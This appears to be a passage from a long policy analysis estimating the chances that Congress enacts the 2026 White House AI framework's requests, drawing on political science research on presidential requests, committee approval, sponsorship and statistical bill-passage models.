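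Members tried twice to use the defense bill for AI and data centers. In June, the House Armed Services Committee rejected data center amendments but kept language on minerals and nuclear energy, according to *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* (Picon and Davidson, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators' effort had gained importance as the debate over AI safety grew. The proposed exemption differs from the antitrust request in the framework, which concerned copyright holders bargaining collectively with AI companies.

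There is still time for a late addition. The final text of the previous defense act came out in early December and became law within two weeks. But supporters of preemption had the same chance in 2025 and failed, despite a unified government and a public request from the president.

### Requests with bills of their own

Members of Congress had written bills on several of the smaller requests before the framework came out. The NO FAKES Act, which a bipartisan group reintroduced in April 2025, would give people a federal right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness. In September 2025 Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. That November, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make employers report job losses caused by AI. It only loosely matches the White House's workforce request, which was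 for more federal research and didn't mention new duties for employers.

None of the three appears to have become law. They are still worth recording because many of the successes in the technology list were bills already under way before the proposal. The evidence that Congress is working on the free speech requests is weaker. Blackburn's draft broadly follows the framework, but it is only a discussion draft.

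### Scores for the seven areas

An area counts as enacted if Congress has passed all the requests in it, partly enacted if Congress has passed only part of them, and dropped if the White House has withdrawn it. Every other area counts as pending, because Trump's term runs until January 2029 and the White House can keep asking.

By that standard, six of the seven areas are pending, more because there is time left than because they have progressed. All the current bills expire on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers after that. If the window closes with this Congress, the six areas will count as failures unless the lame-duck session acts on them.

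Adding the framework's 19 requests to the 77 in the technology and non-technology lists lowers the share enacted at least in part from 40 to 34 percent and the share enacted in full from 22 to 18 percent. The framework is less than nine months old, so some of that drop may reverse.

| Area | Score on December 5, 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Children and parents | Pending | The Take It Down Act came before the framework; the June trade has produced no law |
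| Communities | Partly enacted | Permitting and electricity costs partly enacted; nothing on scams, national security expertise or small businesses |
| Creators and copyright | Pending | NO FAKES Act introduced before the framework |
| Free speech | Pending | No law, and little sign of work on one |
| Innovation | Pending | SANDBOX Act introduced before the framework |
| Workforce | Pending | A loosely matching bill on reporting job losses |
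| Preemption | Pending | Two failures in 2025; the June 2026 draft has not become law |

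## Conditions in Congress that predict passage

The strongest measured sign that a bill will become law is that a committee has approved it or one chamber has passed it. Party control has had only a small effect on whether presidents' own requests succeed, though it gets more attention in the news. Forecasters also rely on some signs, such as a place in a must-pass bill, whose effects nobody has measured in a way that converts into a probability.

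### Unified and divided government

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws under divided government as under unified government. Edwards, Barrett and Peake objected in *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (1997) that counting only enacted laws misses the proposals that divided government blocked. They found 638 significant proposals that Congress seriously considered between 1947 and 1992 but did not pass, and presidents had taken a position on 519 of them.

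One study estimated that an important bill had about a 37 percent chance of passing under unified government and a 29 percent chance under divided government. The difference came from bills that the president opposed.

| Important bills, 1947–1992 | Unified | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the president opposed | 12% | 37% |
| Failure rate when the president opposed the bill | 92% | 94% |
| Failure rate when the president supported the bill | 54% (135 of 248) | 53% (167 of 316) |

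The last row applies to a White House framework, because the framework consists of things the president wants. Edwards and colleagues cite Jon Bond and Richard Fleisher's *The President in the Legislative Arena* (1990) among the works that describe divided government as only one of many obstacles to a bill.

The 53 percent figure is probably too low, because Edwards and colleagues counted any law the president signed as one the president supported, and presidents sign more laws written by the other party under divided government. Still, the historical cases resemble the coming one. In all but one of the divided Congresses, a Republican president faced a Democratic majority in at least one chamber, as Trump will from January 2027.

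State of the Union requests have also succeeded only modestly more often under unified government (about 2 in 5) than under divided government (about 1 in 3). The gap is smaller for Trump and Biden. Congress enacted at least part of 21 of their 90 requests (23 percent) under unified government and 23 of 116 (20 percent) under divided government.

Divided government matters more for the total number of major laws. *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* classified 17,663 public laws by significance and found that divided government cut the number of landmark laws by about 30 percent. That total includes Congress's own initiatives, which a president can veto. In 2027 and 2028, a forecaster should therefore lower the odds more for an AI bill that Democrats write and Trump dislikes than for a request from Trump's own framework.

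### The size of the majority and the votes of the minority

A party can control both chambers and still have too few seats to pass much alone. Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, examined major proposals from 1975 to 1998 and concluded that parties affect gridlock in a more complex way than the usual contrast between unified and divided government suggests. Jones explains gridlock by both how far apart the parties are and how they divide the seats.

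James Curry and Frances Lee have found that most laws pass with votes from both parties. The best evidence is what happened to the 254 priorities that majority parties in Congress had from 1985 to 2016. These were the policies in their leaders' opening speeches and the bills that the leaders put in their reserved slots.

- They got most of what they wanted on 20 percent, some of it on 31 percent and nothing on 49 percent.
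- On 79 percent of the successes, most of the minority party voted in favor in at least one chamber.
- On 86 percent of the successes, at least one top minority leader endorsed the law.
- On only ten priorities (4 percent) did the majority get most of what it wanted against the opposition of the minority and its leaders. Nine of the ten came under unified government.

These success rates are close to those of presidents' formal proposals. Majority parties have become more united since the 1980s, but they have not become more successful, and their failure rate has risen.

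Large, united majorities are the exception. Three of the ten purely partisan successes came in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats had close to 60 senators. Democrats will have 56 in January 2027, so a bill that needs 60 votes will require support from at least four Republicans.

For a request from Trump, Republicans will instead be the minority, and the endorsement to look for will be that of a Democratic chamber leader, who also controls whether the bill gets a vote. An endorsement from the other party's leaders can't be turned into a likelihood ratio, because the record covers how often they endorsed requests that succeeded but not those that failed.

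### Time left in the Congress

Congress passes most of its laws late in its two-year term. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 240 of that Congress's 274 laws under its second year, and about 61 percent of the 274 came after mid-October 2024. The current Congress passed 72 laws in its first year, according to the National Archives' *119th Congress*, and had enacted 101 after 534 days, by Legis1's count.

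The rush at the end of a Congress mostly helps bills that have already advanced. According to the Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* (2024), 15,366 bills had been introduced by June 1, 2024. Of these, 539 had passed the House, 189 had passed the Senate and 81 had passed both. Only 64 had become law, which left 583 that had passed at least one chamber but were not yet law.

Congress enacted another 210 laws before it ended. Even if all of them came from those 583 bills, only 36 percent of the bills would have become law. The real figure must be lower, since some of the 210 had surely not passed either chamber by June.

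The base rate should account for the time left in a Congress through the length of the forecast window, instead of time left being treated as a separate sign. A forecaster who lowers a same-Congress rate, such as the 20 percent for the technology cases, because little time remains may count the limited time twice, unless the proposal came out unusually late in the Congress.

### Committee approval

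Most bills die in committee. Committees approved 13.2 percent of the 51,762 bills introduced in the House from 1993 to early 2011, according to *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012). Nearly 90 percent of the bills that a committee recommends then pass a floor vote in that chamber.

Approval rates vary widely by committee. The House Appropriations Committee recommended about half of its bills, while Ways and Means, which handles taxes, recommended only 7 percent. The low tax figure is partly misleading because committees often combine the contents of many tax bills into one larger bill, and the originals then count as dead.

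Committees also approve small bills more readily than large ones. The words that most strongly predicted survival included "designate" and "located", which appear in the titles of bills that name post offices and other federal buildings. Committees approve broad AI bills less often than building names, and approval of a broad AI bill is a less reliable sign of enactment because disputed bills have more difficulty in the later stages.

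### Who sponsors the bill

Bills sponsored by majority-party members do clearly better in committee. In the House data, they survived two to five times as often as minority members' bills. A Scholars Strategy Network summary of research by political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman puts the advantage at three to five times for hearings, markups and committee approval. Volden and Wiseman conclude that most of the majority's advantage arises in House committees, before any floor vote.

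Committee chairs do better still, but the size of their advantage depends on the chamber. Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, scored every member from 1973 to 2015 on how far their bills advanced. The score gives more credit for later stages and for important bills, and averages 1 in each chamber.

| Position | Effect on the House score | Effect on the Senate score |
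|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority party | +0.47 | +0.41 |
| Subcommittee chair | +0.76 | +0.18 |
| Committee chair | +3.12 | +1.09 |

The effects allow for seniority, vote share and other differences between members. A chair's sponsorship is therefore a better sign of passage in the House than in the Senate. The effects can't be converted into a probability that a particular bill will pass, because the score covers all of a member's bills, and chairs may also introduce more of them.

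The House figure is probably too high for today. According to Vanderbilt University's *Alan Wiseman on Effective Lawmaking* (2022), House chairs averaged 3.6 passed bills per Congress until the 1990s but only 1.3 by 2020. Republicans moved power from chairs to party leaders after taking control of the House in 1995, and both parties have continued to do so.

Chair sponsorship can also result from a bill's progress. Thomas and Grofman explain in *Determinants of legislative success* that when a committee rewrites a bill heavily, it may issue a "clean bill" with a new number and the chair or a subcommittee chair as sponsor. In that case, the chair's name shows only that the committee has already acted.

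A committee chair's support does not guarantee passage in the Senate. Chuck Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee in 2018, but his version of Trump's immigration framework got 39 votes. A bill can also lose a supportive chair after an election. Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act as chair of the Senate commerce committee, but a Democrat will hold that post once the new majority organizes the chamber.

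### Cosponsors from both parties

A sponsor could plausibly build support in either of two ways. Cosponsors from both parties may convince committee chairs that a bill will pass easily. Enthusiastic support from the majority party alone may appeal more to party leaders, who want laws that set their party apart. Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker from 1999 to 2007, would bring up a bill only if most of the majority party supported it.

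The evidence favors the first theory. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022), in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, measured the share of each member's cosponsors who came from the other party, for all public bills from 1973 to 2016. Members with a larger share had more success with their bills. This held for both majority and minority members, and the advantage persisted as the parties grew further apart. It also held when they compared the same member across Congresses, so the link is not just a result of some members being better at both attracting cosponsors from the other party and advancing bills. The link is especially strong in committee and on the floor.

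The measure is the share of a bill's cosponsors who belong to the party opposing the sponsor's. For example, a bill by Representative Robert Aderholt, a Republican, scored 67 percent because two of its three cosponsors were Democrats. The raw number of cosponsors would be misleading because bills gain cosponsors as they advance, and a long list partly reflects progress a bill has already made.

The share can also mislead when the list is short. The June 2026 draft on AI preemption had one Republican and one Democratic author, an even split, but House Democrats rejected it within hours. A forecaster should look for a balanced list that is also long, and check whether it includes senior members of the committee in charge.

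The study compares members, not individual bills, so it shows the direction of the effect but does not give a likelihood ratio for any one bill.

### A companion bill in the other chamber

A companion bill is a matching bill that a member introduces in the other chamber. It lets both chambers work on the proposal at the same time and shows that it has at least one supporter in each. Forecasting models for state legislatures, such as the one in *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), include sponsorship from both chambers as one of many inputs.

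Introducing a companion bill takes little effort, though, so on its own it is weak evidence that a proposal will become law. Clinton's health plan had a companion, and neither bill reached a floor vote in its chamber. Passage by the other chamber is much stronger evidence than introduction there, but of the 539 bills that had passed the House by June 2024, only 81, or 15 percent, had also passed the Senate. When the Senate passes a senator's bill, the outcome in the House depends partly on whether the same party controls both chambers, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*.

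### Access to a must-pass vehicle

Many proposals become law inside another bill, as 7 of the 17 successful requests in the technology list did. The Center for Effective Lawmaking finds that about half of senators' bills that reach the Senate floor never go to the House as separate bills. Fewer of these bills now fail, because Congress has put the language of more of them into larger packages that became law.

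So whether a particular bill passes is a poor guide to whether its contents become law. A bill can also become law with almost none of its original text. H.R. 3590 began as a short bill on housing taxes for service members and became the 906-page Affordable Care Act. H.R. 34 began as a bill of about 30 pages on tsunami warnings and became the 21st Century Cures Act, a 312-page health research law.

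In 2025, there were two attempts to preempt state AI laws, one through the reconciliation bill and one through the defense bill, but both bills became law without the provision. The existence of a bill that could carry a proposal is therefore weak evidence that the proposal will pass.

Nobody has counted how many provisions try for a place in a must-pass bill and fail, so the 7 successes have no denominator. Several kinds of evidence are worth more than a sponsor's stated hope:

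- The provision is in the text that both chambers have already passed.
- The chair of the committee responsible for the subject has agreed to its inclusion.
- The provision complies with the bill's special rules, such as the Byrd rule for reconciliation.
- The leaders who negotiate the final text want it, and no group of members whose votes they need has threatened to vote against the bill over it.

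The 2025 moratorium did not fully meet any of these conditions. It had passed only the House, it had to be rewritten to comply with the Byrd rule, and a Republican senator opposed it.

### Statistical models of bill passage

Several researchers have trained models to combine such signs. Even a useless model can look accurate, because nearly all bills fail. Of the 15,366 bills in the Erdős Institute's data, only 64 had become law, so a model that predicted failure for every bill would have been 99.6 percent accurate without identifying any of the laws.

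A better test is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. A forecaster should then compare the score with that of someone who always gives the base rate:

> skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ base rate's Brier score)

A skill of zero means that the model adds nothing to the base rate, and 100 percent means perfect foresight.

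#### Committee survival

Yano and colleagues trained their model on House bills from 1993 through 2008 and tested it on the 6,571 bills of the next Congress. The basic version used 3,731 features, including the month of introduction and the sponsor's party, state, identity and committee posts. They then added the words of the bill and estimates of how committee members would vote, based on their votes on similar bills.

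| Forecast for 2009–2010 | Error rate | Correctly predicted survivors, out of 828 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bill dies | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor and committee features | 11.8% | 119 | 69 |
| The same, with all the text features | 9.6% | 314 | 120 |

The error rate fell by only three points, but the full model identified 38 percent of the bills that survived, and 72 percent of the bills it picked survived. The results were similar for the two previous Congresses. Adding an estimate of the chair's preferences alone improved the basic model as much as adding one for the whole committee, which supports the common view that the chair largely decides which bills survive.

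#### Enactment

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016; journal version 2017) addresses the harder task of predicting enactment. The data cover 68,863 House and Senate bills from 2001 to 2015, of which Congress enacted 2,513. Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one, repeating this seven times.

The model scores each sentence of a bill by whether its wording is more typical of enacted or failed bills. It combines these scores with factors such as the sponsor's party and seniority, committee position, number of cosponsors, subject, length and date.

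The table also gives the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen law above a randomly chosen failed bill. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information used | AUC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0% |
| Text at introduction | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0% |
| Context at introduction | 0.83 | 0.031 | 11% |
| Text and context at introduction | 0.85 | 0.029 | 17% |
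| Latest text and context | 0.96 | 0.021 | 40% |

The 0.96 is impressive, but forecasters usually face a different question. About 87 percent of bills never get a second version, because they never advance, so a newer version is evidence that a bill has already advanced. For a newly introduced bill, the fair figure is a skill of 17 percent.

The forecasts for the Affordable Care Act have a similar problem. The model gave the bill a 23 percent chance of becoming law at introduction and a 60 percent chance with its latest text. But at introduction the bill dealt with service members' housing taxes, not health reform.

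#### GovTrack's prognosis

In 2012, GovTrack, a website that tracks bills in Congress, began publishing each bill's percentage chance of becoming law. Blackman (2012), in *Will a bill become law?*, quotes GovTrack's list of factors, which included the bill's title, the sponsor's party and committee role, senior committee members among the cosponsors, support from both parties, and whether the sponsor had introduced the same bill in the previous Congress.

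By 2017 GovTrack was showing forecasts from PredictGov, a project that Nay helped build. Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?* (2017) credits PredictGov with foreseeing the failure of that year's bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, which it gave a 15 percent chance. That was a sensible forecast, but one failure is weak support for it, because a 30 percent forecast would also have implied that the bill would probably fail. The 15 percent was also several times the rate for ordinary bills.

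#### Language models

General-purpose language models can produce a forecast from a bill's summary alone, but they are hard to test on old bills because a model trained on text written after a vote may repeat the result from its training data. *Large Language Models* (2024), on the use of such models in economics, includes prompts for predicting whether a bill will pass each chamber. One version instructs the model to use no information from after the bill's introduction, but this can't remove what the model already learned. The only safe test uses bills whose outcome was still open when the training data ended.

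*Political Actor Agent* (2024) predicts only roll call votes, using language models to simulate legislators. Most bills fail without getting a roll call, so even perfect vote predictions would leave out the stage where they fail.

Companies now sell forecasts too. FiscalNote says that majority backing, timing, geography and cosponsors from both parties affect its forecasts most. Smith Moses' *How we score bills* describes a score from 0 to 100 percent for state bills, in which GPT-6.1 models rate five of the nine factors. Before using a commercial forecast, a forecaster should ask for the Brier score of the company's past forecasts and the Brier score of the base rate on the same bills.

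### Turning signs into likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears before success than before failure. To use one, a forecaster converts the starting probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster then multiplies the odds by the ratio to get the new odds.

Bills sponsored by the majority party are more likely to win committee approval. In the House of 2005 and 2006, a typical example, committees approved 16.9 percent of the Republican majority's bills and 5.1 percent of the Democrats'. Overall, they approved 11.8 percent of the 6,437 bills introduced.

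1. Committees approved about 760 bills, and Republicans had sponsored 618 of them, or 81.3 percent.
2. The other 5,677 bills died, and Republicans had sponsored 3,037 of them, or 53.5 percent.
3. The likelihood ratio for a majority sponsor is 81.3 ÷ 53.5, or about 1.5.
4. For a minority sponsor, the same steps give 18.7 ÷ 46.5, or about 0.4.

A bill with an 11.8 percent chance has odds of 0.134. Multiplying those odds by 1.52 gives 0.203, or a probability of 16.9 percent, which is the rate for Republican bills. The odds ratio is only 1.5 because majority members sponsor more than half of all bills, including most of those that fail.

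The table gives the ratios that the published figures support.

| Sign | Outcome | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified government | President's request becomes law | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | Edwards and colleagues; Hoffman and Howard |
| Sponsor in the majority | House committee approves the bill | 1.5 (range 1.2 to 1.6) | 0.4 (range 0.3 to 0.6) | Yano and colleagues, nine Congresses |
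| Text model predicts survival | House committee approves the bill | 18 | 0.6 | Yano and colleagues, 2009–2010 |
| Committee has approved the bill | House bill becomes law | 8 to 11 | 0 to 0.2 | Yano and colleagues, with Nay's enactment rate |
| One chamber passed the bill by June of the second year | Bill becomes law by the end of the Congress | Less than 40 | Not measured | Erdős Institute; National Archives |

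The committee approval row is an estimate that combines two datasets. About 4.3 percent of House bills in Nay's data became law, and committees approved 13.2 percent of bills in Yano and colleagues' data. If committees had approved every bill that became law, 33 percent of approved bills would have become law, and the ratio would be 11. If one law in five had skipped committee, the ratio would be 8.

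### Signs that overlap

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each sign adds information the others don't contain. Many signs in Congress are steps in the same process, so multiplying all their ratios would make the forecast far too high.

- **Majority sponsorship and committee approval.** The sponsor's advantage works mainly by getting the bill through committee. After approval, it is mostly used up. Multiplying the 11 by another 1.5 would raise a House bill's chance from 33 to 42 percent for no good reason.
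- **Chair sponsorship and committee approval.** A clean bill carries the chair's name because the committee approved it.
- **Number of cosponsors and progress.** Bills collect cosponsors as they advance.
- **Committee approval and passage by a chamber.** Most bills that pass a chamber went through committee first. The later step replaces the earlier one.
- **Model scores and their inputs.** A GovTrack-style forecast already includes the sponsor's party and bipartisan support.

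The simplest rule is to start from the latest stage the bill has reached, then add evidence about the stages still ahead. Once a bill has passed the House, its sponsor's House committee seat no longer matters, but the number of senators from the other party who support the bill does.

The ratios are also too large for presidential requests. They come from all bills, of which about 4 percent become law. Presidents' requests start with a higher chance, partly because committees take them more seriously. If Congress enacts 21 percent of requests at least in part and committees approve a bill for half of all requests, committee approval can raise the chance to at most 42 percent, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Multiplying the odds by the full 11 would give 75 percent.

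The share of one half is an assumption, since nobody appears to have measured it for White House frameworks, but any plausible share gives a ratio well below 11. A forecaster who starts from the record of presidential requests should therefore treat committee approval as doubling or tripling the odds, and use the larger ratios only for ordinary bills.

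## What a nonbinding announcement tells a forecaster

A forecast about new statutes should usually move very little on the day the White House publishes a framework. The success rates for presidents' requests are calculated only from cases in which the president made a request, so a forecaster who starts from those rates and then raises the estimate because of the announcement counts the announcement twice.

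Someone who had been treating the idea as an ordinary bill, with a chance of under 2 percent, should raise that estimate when a presidential request becomes predictable. Congress enacts 21 to 44 percent of presidential requests at least in part. Trump called for a single national AI standard in November 2025 and ordered advisers to draft recommendations in December, so the preemption request of March 2026 was expected. The new information was in details such as leaving zoning decisions about data centers to the states.

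Whether a forecaster should adjust the base rate after an announcement depends on why announcements and laws are correlated. The White House may be endorsing bills that are already advancing, in which case the bills' progress is better evidence than the announcement. The announcement may also raise the odds of a law by pushing Congress to take up the subject, or lower them by making the subject more partisan.

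### Endorsing what Congress is already doing

The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 is a clear example of an endorsement. Villalobos and colleagues describe a long effort led largely by the Labor Department and Senator Chris Dodd. George H. W. Bush vetoed two versions. Bill Clinton adopted the bill as a campaign theme, asked Congress for it on taking office and signed it within weeks. This would count as a full success in a tally of presidential requests, but Congress needed no persuading, and the bill became law because voters had replaced the president who vetoed it.

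AI policy has similar cases. The Senate had passed the Take It Down Act twice before Trump endorsed it, and senators had negotiated over permits for years before the framework mentioned them. In such cases a forecaster should base the estimate on the stage the bill has reached and give the announcement almost no extra weight.

An endorsement still shows what the president would sign. That matters more from January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any AI bill from the new Congress will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. If Democrats pass something close to a request in the framework, that request is a reason to expect the president to sign it.

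### Whether presidents can move Congress

Villalobos and colleagues also tested whether the way a president presents a proposal affects its fate. For each of their 496 proposals from 1949 to 2010, they scored how strongly the president claimed an election mandate and appealed to bipartisanship, each from 0 to 3, and counted the paragraphs the president spent on it. None of the three had a measurable effect in either the House or the Senate analysis.

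The null result for length is much firmer than the one for mandate claims. Twenty extra paragraphs would raise a proposal's odds by roughly a tenth at most, but the estimate for mandate claims is so imprecise that it rules out very little, probably because few messages contain such claims. The study measures only final outcomes, and its authors allow that rhetoric might matter earlier, for instance in getting a bill out of committee.

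The involvement of government agencies did matter. Villalobos and colleagues placed each proposal on a five-step scale, from one written by White House staff to one written by the departments. They report that moving from one end to the other raised the likelihood of success by about 12 percentage points. That figure appears to average the changes across their four grades of outcome, because the underlying coefficient implies a larger effect on whether anything passes at all:

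> odds multiplier = e^(0.256 × 4 steps) ≈ 2.8

For a proposal with average prospects, that is the difference between about a 32 percent and a 57 percent chance of at least partial enactment.

The paper describes this as a benefit of highlighting expert input, but its data show who developed each proposal, according to published records, not what the president said about it. A White House therefore can't get the benefit by adding a sentence about experts. The cause is also uncertain, because White House staff may keep the most contested proposals for themselves. The study adjusts for complexity and public prominence but doesn't measure controversy directly. Rudalevige's earlier finding in the same direction isn't independent support, because the two datasets overlap.

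Two presidential advisers wrote the AI framework, which puts it at step one or two of the scale. If the average proposal sits in the middle, a 21 percent chance for one of the framework's components would fall to between 14 and 17 percent. The 21 percent comes from Trump's and Biden's recent requests, so it may already include part of that reduction.

#### Going over Congress's head

The best evidence that presidents can influence Congress comes from televised speeches. Canes-Wrone (2001), in *The President's Legislative Influence from Public Appeals*, examined 1,124 budget requests from Eisenhower to Clinton. When the president promoted a request in a national address, Congress enacted a funding change 12 to 13 percentage points closer to the one requested. For example, if a president asked for a 20 percent increase and Congress would otherwise have given 2 percent, a speech would bring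 the increase to 14 or 15 percent. Unified government helped presidents by about the same amount in the same data.

Canes-Wrone argues that a speech draws attention to an issue without changing many minds about it. Members of Congress listen more to voters on issues that voters are watching, so a speech helps only if voters already agree with the president. Presidents seem to know this, since in the 88 cases with polling they went on television only once for a proposal that most people opposed, when Richard Nixon wanted more money for space in 1972.

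Canes-Wrone estimated presidents' decisions to speak about a political fight together with the fight's result, and found that presidents were more likely to give a speech when they expected to do badly without one. Some scholars had suspected instead that presidents speak about fights they are going to win anyway, to claim the credit.

According to Villalobos and colleagues, George Edwards doubts that presidents can win the public over, finds that their campaigns are as likely to backfire as to succeed, and recommends bargaining in private instead. He thinks presidents can "facilitate" change when conditions already favor it, according to *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage. This is compatible with Canes-Wrone, who also assumes that opinion hardly moves. Richard Powell and Dean Schloyer disagree more sharply with Canes-Wrone. They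 studied 330 controversial House votes from 1961 to 1992 and doubted that presidential appeals scare Congress into supporting the president, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Not So Bully*.

None of this applies easily to a framework, which is a short document on a website. Few voters see it, so it can't raise public attention the way a prime-time speech did. Congress also has to pass budgets every year, whereas the main risk to any one component of a framework is that Congress never takes it up. Canes-Wrone says that the budget results would not capture influence over the agenda, which is the influence a framework would need.

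The condition about public opinion does carry over. In *A Theory of Presidents' Public Agenda Setting* (Canes-Wrone 2001), even the threat of publicity can win concessions, but not when the president would rather Congress paid less attention to voters. A forecaster can therefore check the polls on each component separately. Protecting households from data centers' power costs is easy to promote in a speech, but blocking state AI laws is probably harder to promote.

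The framework did not visibly set Congress's agenda in its first six months. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### Whether the announcement hardens the other party

Frances Lee argues in *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) that a president's involvement pushes the parties apart. The president's party benefits when the president succeeds, while the other party gains little and may lose, so the other party's members have a reason to vote no even on a policy they could accept. In Senate votes from 1981 to 2004, Lee found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda than on other items, even after accounting for the subject of the vote. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Lee finds that senators use floor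 debate to embarrass their opponents even on matters with broad support.

Lee measured how far apart the parties voted, not how often proposals fail, and the data include only subjects that reached a vote. The effect should hurt a proposal most when the president needs votes from the other party, as Trump will for any statute in 2027 and 2028. The Senate's immigration votes of February 2018 fit the pattern. The version modeled on Trump's framework got 39 votes, and a bipartisan compromise got 54. But Trump's version also included much larger demands, so its content alone may explain the gap.

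Publicity can also do harm by leaving members of Congress less room to change position later. Modern presidents may not be trying to win over opponents. Brookings' *Going Partisan* describes presidents who travel mostly to states they won and rally their own voters, which has a modest effect on their party's support in Congress.

Hardening explains little of the record on AI preemption so far. Republican governors opposed preemption in 2025, and a Republican senator led the move to strike it from the reconciliation bill. A dry document probably provokes less opposition than Trump's own posts did. The historical success rates already include any harm presidents do to a proposal by asking for it, so a forecaster should not lower the estimate again without a specific sign, such as Democratic leaders walking away from negotiations.

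### Features that make an announcement informative

The White House can publish a list of requests with almost no effort or sacrifice. An announcement is more useful to a forecaster when it includes an effort or concession that an administration would make only if it meant to get a law passed. The table compares four such features against frameworks whose outcomes are known.

| Proposal | Bill text | Backers in Congress at release | Concession to opponents | Deadline | Enacted at least in part in the same Congress |
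|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, 1993 | Two months later | Democratic leaders | Few | None | 0 of 5 |
| Education, 2001 | No | Negotiators from both parties | Private school vouchers, dropped early | Expired authorization | 6 of 6 |
| Social Security, 2005 | No | No agreed plan | None | None | 0 of 2 |
| Taxes, 2017 | No | Leaders who helped write it | None | None | 17 of 17 |
| Immigration, 2018 | Three weeks later | None | Path to citizenship for 1.8 million people | March 2018, eased by a court | 1 of 4 |
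| AI, 2026 | No | None | States keep some powers | None | 2 of 19 so far |

**Bill text** is a weaker predictor of passage than one would expect. The two big successes had none, and the proposal with the most complete text failed. Text still helps, because committees can start work at once and a forecaster can see what the White House means. But when the White House writes an entire bill by itself, it has not yet found out what Congress will accept.

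**Named sponsors** look more useful, especially members who helped write the document or agreed to negotiate before it came out. They separate the education and tax proposals from the rest, though six famous cases can't establish a rule. No member of Congress attached their name to the AI framework. The FRONTIER Act has text and sponsors from both parties, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who also released the June draft. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the act would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, after the Democrats' election win, Trahan published a summary under which stricter state laws would stand. A forecaster can track changes like that in a bill but not in a framework.

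A concession is informative if it hurts the president's standing with supporters, as giving up vouchers did for Bush. The AI framework's allowances for state zoning and child protection are real concessions, but they mostly removed objections that had defeated the 2025 moratorium.

A deadline matters to a forecast when something happens if Congress misses it, such as a law expiring. In March, the White House said it hoped to work with Congress "over the next few months." Those months have passed, but they were not a deadline because nothing was set to happen when they ended.

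A veto threat is more useful for forecasting competing bills than for forecasting the president's own request. It comes when a bill is near a vote, and it lowers the chance that the bill will pass in its current form. The 2018 threat helped stop a compromise but did not help the president's version pass.

**Repeated effort** by the president and senior staff is rare. In *Going Public as a Legislative Weapon*, Barrett (2005) looked at 253 significant bills under Carter, Reagan and the first Bush and found that presidents took most of them to the public only a few times. In an earlier paper that Canes-Wrone cites, Barrett found that presidents succeeded more often on issues they mentioned more. But Siewert found that White House lobbying can be a sign of trouble, so effort should raise a forecast only when opposition isn't growing at the same time.

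Public doubt from inside the administration is easier to interpret. In September 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche rejected new AI laws, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*). He pointed to existing law and was probably talking more about new rules for companies than about preemption. Even so, a forecaster should lower the odds for components that would create new duties, because the department that would enforce them isn't asking for them.

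### Policy without a statute

An administration can also change policy while its requests to Congress go nowhere. Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 did not itself override any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out. It set agencies to work against state laws by other means:

- The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
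- States with "onerous" AI laws became ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, the money left over after building networks. The Senate had struck a broader condition on broadband money from the reconciliation bill five months earlier.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of those onerous laws by March 11. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that it had missed the date and still had no public list after the Justice Department went to court in late April.

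The first test came in Colorado, whose 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination" covered systems used in lending, admissions and hiring. It was the only state law the order mentioned, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge it on April 9. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Justice Department, 2026). According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

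On May 14, about five months after the order, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state law that Trump had singled out. This happened without an act of Congress and before any court had ruled. The order may have contributed little to the change. Proskauer describes efforts to amend the law that were under way before xAI sued, and an industry lawsuit might have been enough without the order.

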